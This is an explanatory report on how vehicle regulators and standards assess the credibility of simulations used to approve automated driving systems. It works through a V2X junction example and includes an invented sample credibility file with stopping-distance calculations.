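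The United States is a party to the 1998 agreement that covers GTR 26. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each member is expected to start incorporating all or part of a regulation made under the agreement into its own rules, and to give written reasons if it cannot. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles in the United States, so no authority there would approve a credibility file before sale. For now, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rule-making, lists testing methods among the proposed chapters and gives July 2027 as the end of the comment period.

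### What assessors look for

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March 2026 that the regulations rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of vehicles in service and its safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account, describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to be sold. At the junction, an assessor would therefore look more for a convincing reason to believe the manufacturer's own claim than for a pass in a prescribed test.

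Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes several paragraphs of Regulation 185 on how assessors judge the tests. Assessors check whether the simulated, track and road results together cover enough situations to support the safety case, and whether the tests are consistent and relevant. The manufacturer has to explain how it chose the scenarios and what measures and targets it used for coverage. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, also writes that distance driven is not evidence under the regulation, but none of the paragraphs it quotes rules out distance as evidence.

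Assessors can also run their own tests to confirm the manufacturer's claims. According to a European Commission proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), these tests may be virtual if they stay within the scope and capability of the toolchain, the set of linked programs that produces the simulated results. But if an assessor reruns the junction in the manufacturer's simulator, any error in the simulated truck will affect both results. A track test with a real truck could expose that error.

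Monitoring after approval gives the manufacturer new measurements, including near misses, to compare with its simulations. A Commission paper of October 2026, as GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, tested two near-miss measures on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Time to collision scored 0.832 and distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 means perfect separation of crashes from normal driving. Both measures help distinguish dangerous from normal driving, but they do not show how many crashes to expect.

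### European rules already in force

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets European Union approval rules for fully automated vehicles. It covers vehicles operating in a predefined area, vehicles on a fixed route between two points, and automated parking. It includes criteria for assessing a manufacturer's results from virtual toolchains.

The manufacturer sets its own safety target, but the regulation gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an example. Showing this on the road with 95% confidence would take 30 million hours without a death, by the rule of three. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles running ten hours a day would need more than eight years to drive that long.

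The junction example shows how demanding the target is. Suppose, as before, that an equipped car meets a hidden crossing car once every 10,000 km and that the function fails in 0.1% of these encounters. At an average of 50 km/h, the function would fail once every 200,000 hours. If one failure in 50 killed someone, this situation alone would cause 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, the entire allowance.

An annex to UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) also sets out principles for judging the credibility of virtual toolchains. The regulation applies to driver assistance that continuously helps with both steering and speed but leaves the driver responsible. Neither this regulation nor Regulation 185 covers a function that only warns the driver of a hidden car.

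### The credibility file, item by item

Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, provide voluntary guidance from the Commission's research centre. They deal in turn with how the manufacturer manages its simulation, how it describes it, how it verifies and validates it, and how an assessor judges its credibility. For a test like the one at the junction, a tester can arrange the file under seven items:

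1. **Intended use.** The tester states the claim that the simulation is meant to support. "Testing V2X safety" is too vague for an assessor to check. "Showing that the car can stop from 50 km/h if it receives a message 30 m before the crossing point" makes clear that the brakes and processing delays matter and the camera image does not.
2. **Assumptions and limits.** An amendment to GTR 26 that went to the vote in June requires manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A useful entry also gives the direction of the error. For example, if the signal passes through the simulated truck, warnings arrive too early and the function looks safer than it is.
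3. **Management of models and data.** The file records the version of every program and map, the origin of every measurement and the changes since the last validation. The EU regulation defines an identification number for the driving software that is relevant to approval. Logging it with each run lets an assessor check that the simulated car used the software submitted for approval.
4. **Staff competence.** The file names the people who built, ran and reviewed the simulation and describes their relevant experience. This matters most where two specialists' work meets. A radio engineer and a brake engineer can each do their own part correctly and still count the same delay twice.
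5. **Input uncertainty.** Each important input needs a range as well as a best estimate. The tester then varies the inputs to find out how far each one moves the result. If the result is close to the limit, this shows which input to measure more accurately.
6. **Verification and validation tests.** Verification checks that the programs compute what their developers intended, and includes the checks on linked simulators described earlier. For validation, the file should state the largest acceptable difference from real measurements, fixed before the comparison, and show that the team did not use the same measurements to adjust the model.
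7. **Range of validity.** The results hold only for conditions that the validation tests represent. Good agreement at 30 and 50 km/h is reasonable evidence for 40 km/h, but not for 70 km/h or a wet road.

In comments on the draft of GTR 26, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an industry group for American carmakers, called the requirements for simulation credibility extremely prescriptive because they cover even the qualifications of individual staff. It also complained that they set no clear benchmark for "sufficient" validation, so testing could go on indefinitely. The group still supported adopting the regulation.

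The complaint about staff is weaker than the one about benchmarks. Several errors in the VOICES tests arose between programs that different organisations had built, and an assessor who sees only the final result may miss them. No single accuracy limit would work for all simulations, because the acceptable error depends on the margin. But without an agreed benchmark, two authorities could judge the same file differently.

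Official guidance may reduce such differences, and it could be adopted in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). The texts themselves also need revision. In September 2026, the United Kingdom listed requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions with no matching requirement.

Governments are also discussing whether other UN vehicle regulations should allow virtual tests in place of physical ones. Britain and the European Commission have based a proposal on Regulation 185. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the unresolved issues include credibility levels, uncertainties, safety margins and the qualifications that the authorities' assessors should have.

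### ISO/PAS 34506

ISO/PAS 34506, published on 7 October 2026, gives manufacturers and authorities a common method for part of this work: qualifying virtual test environments for automated driving (ISO, 2026). It covers both open-loop and closed-loop tests. In an open-loop test, the software receives a fixed sequence of inputs, such as a recorded approach to the junction, and its brake command does not change the inputs that follow. In a closed-loop test, the simulated car slows down when the software brakes, and the software receives new inputs from the car's new position.

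Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reports that the scheme has three levels. The following examples show what each could involve at the junction:

| Level | Example at the junction |
|---|---|
| Performance of the simulation environment | The simulated car stops where the real one did in a matching track test |
| Process of developing it | The developers repeat the relevant checks after changing the map or the vehicle model |
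| Use of the environment | The tester does not use a simulator qualified for dry roads to judge braking on ice |

Covering all three makes sense because a carefully developed simulator can still be inaccurate, and an accurate one can still be used for the wrong purpose.

The specification does not cover validating individual simulation models, such as sensor or vehicle dynamics models, or evaluating the driving system's performance. A manufacturer could therefore qualify its test environment and still have to show separately that the model of the signal behind the truck is accurate and that the car brakes safely.

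Highways News reports that the specification can support the evidence for Regulation 185 but does not replace the regulation's requirements. Wayve, which develops automated driving software and contributed to the specification, hopes it will be extended to cover the latest simulation methods.

### Radio models and cooperating vehicles

GlobalAutoRegs reports that connectivity is on the agenda for the second phase of work on Regulation 185 and GTR 26. The new working group is due to hold its first meeting in The Hague on 7–11 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals. Specific UN requirements for cooperative functions are therefore probably years away. Until then, a manufacturer whose automated car relies on V2X messages has to justify that reliance under the general rules.

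The 2022 EU regulation only partly covers communication. Its definition of critical scenarios includes connectivity and miscommunication, so tests can legitimately include failed messages. Manufacturers must also describe any functions outside the vehicle, such as infrastructure it needs. But the regulation leaves out a common data format for platoons that mix vehicles of different makes, because standardisation was still under way.

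The EU rules for automated parking are more specific. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) allows a parking system to use sensors and markers installed in the car park. Any information the system relies on from outside the vehicle must be available, compatible and secure during operation. The manufacturer alone is responsible for meeting the requirements, even if another company runs the equipment. This closes a gap that remains at the junction, where the road operator is responsible for the roadside unit.

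The parking tests also include moving objects hidden from view, but passing them would provide little evidence about the junction. At the maximum speed of 30 km/h, the approaching car would need only 10 m to stop. It could stop in time without V2X, because its own sensors detect the crossing car at 15 m.

None of these provisions specifies how accurate a radio model must be. The manufacturer has to propose a required accuracy and explain why it is sufficient for the claim. For the junction case, the manufacturer could set a limit on the error in the distance remaining when the first message arrives.

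### A sample file for the junction

The following file is an invented example. The system under test is the approaching car's software and brakes, from the moment its radio decodes a usable message.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Show that the car can stop from up to 50 km/h if it decodes a usable message at least 30 m before the crossing point |
| Assumptions and limits | Dry, level road; honest sender; the software brakes on the first message; the truck's effect on the signal has not been validated |
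| Models and data | Versions of CARLA, SUMO, OMNeT++, the map and the driving software; logs of 3,000 simulated runs, all without a collision |
| Staff | Names and experience of the people who built and ran the simulation, and of a reviewer who did neither |
| Input uncertainty | Reaction time 0.5 ± 0.1 s; braking 6 ± 0.5 m/s²; the car's own position ± 1 m |
| Validation tests | 20 track approaches, each simulated again with the measured inputs; stopping points differ by no more than 1 m |
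| Range of validity | 30 to 50 km/h on dry asphalt, with the tested software and brakes |

With the best estimates, the car needs 23 m to stop from 50 km/h. With the slowest reaction and the weakest braking in the file, it needs

d = 13.9 × 0.6 + 13.9²/(2 × 5.5) ≈ 8.3 + 17.6 = 25.9 m.

Adding 1 m for the position error and 1 m for the largest difference in the validation tests gives 27.9 m, which leaves 2.1 m to spare. Adding up the worst cases is cautious, because all four errors are unlikely to reach their limits together. If they are independent, the tester can combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares:

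√(1.4² + 1.5² + 1² + 1²) ≈ 2.5 m.

The stopping distance would then be about 25.5 m. The claim holds with either method.

The file supports the claim that a car has enough room to stop from 50 km/h on a dry road if it decodes a usable message at least 30 m before the crossing point. At 95% confidence, the 20 track approaches cannot rule out that up to 14% of real approaches would differ from the simulation by more than 1 m. But even with the worst inputs, the difference would have to exceed 3.1 m to make the claim false. The claim also depends on staying within the range of validity, because from 60 km/h the car would need 31.5 m to stop even with the best estimates.

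The file does not support the claim that V2X prevents a collision in at least 99.9% of approaches with a hidden crossing car. In Europe, only about one car in a hundred has a V2X radio, so most hidden cars would send no message. The file would not support the claim even if it were limited to crossing cars with radios, because every run starts with a message that has already arrived. To find out how often a message arrives in time, the tester would need to measure reception past many different trucks, on both quiet and crowded channels.
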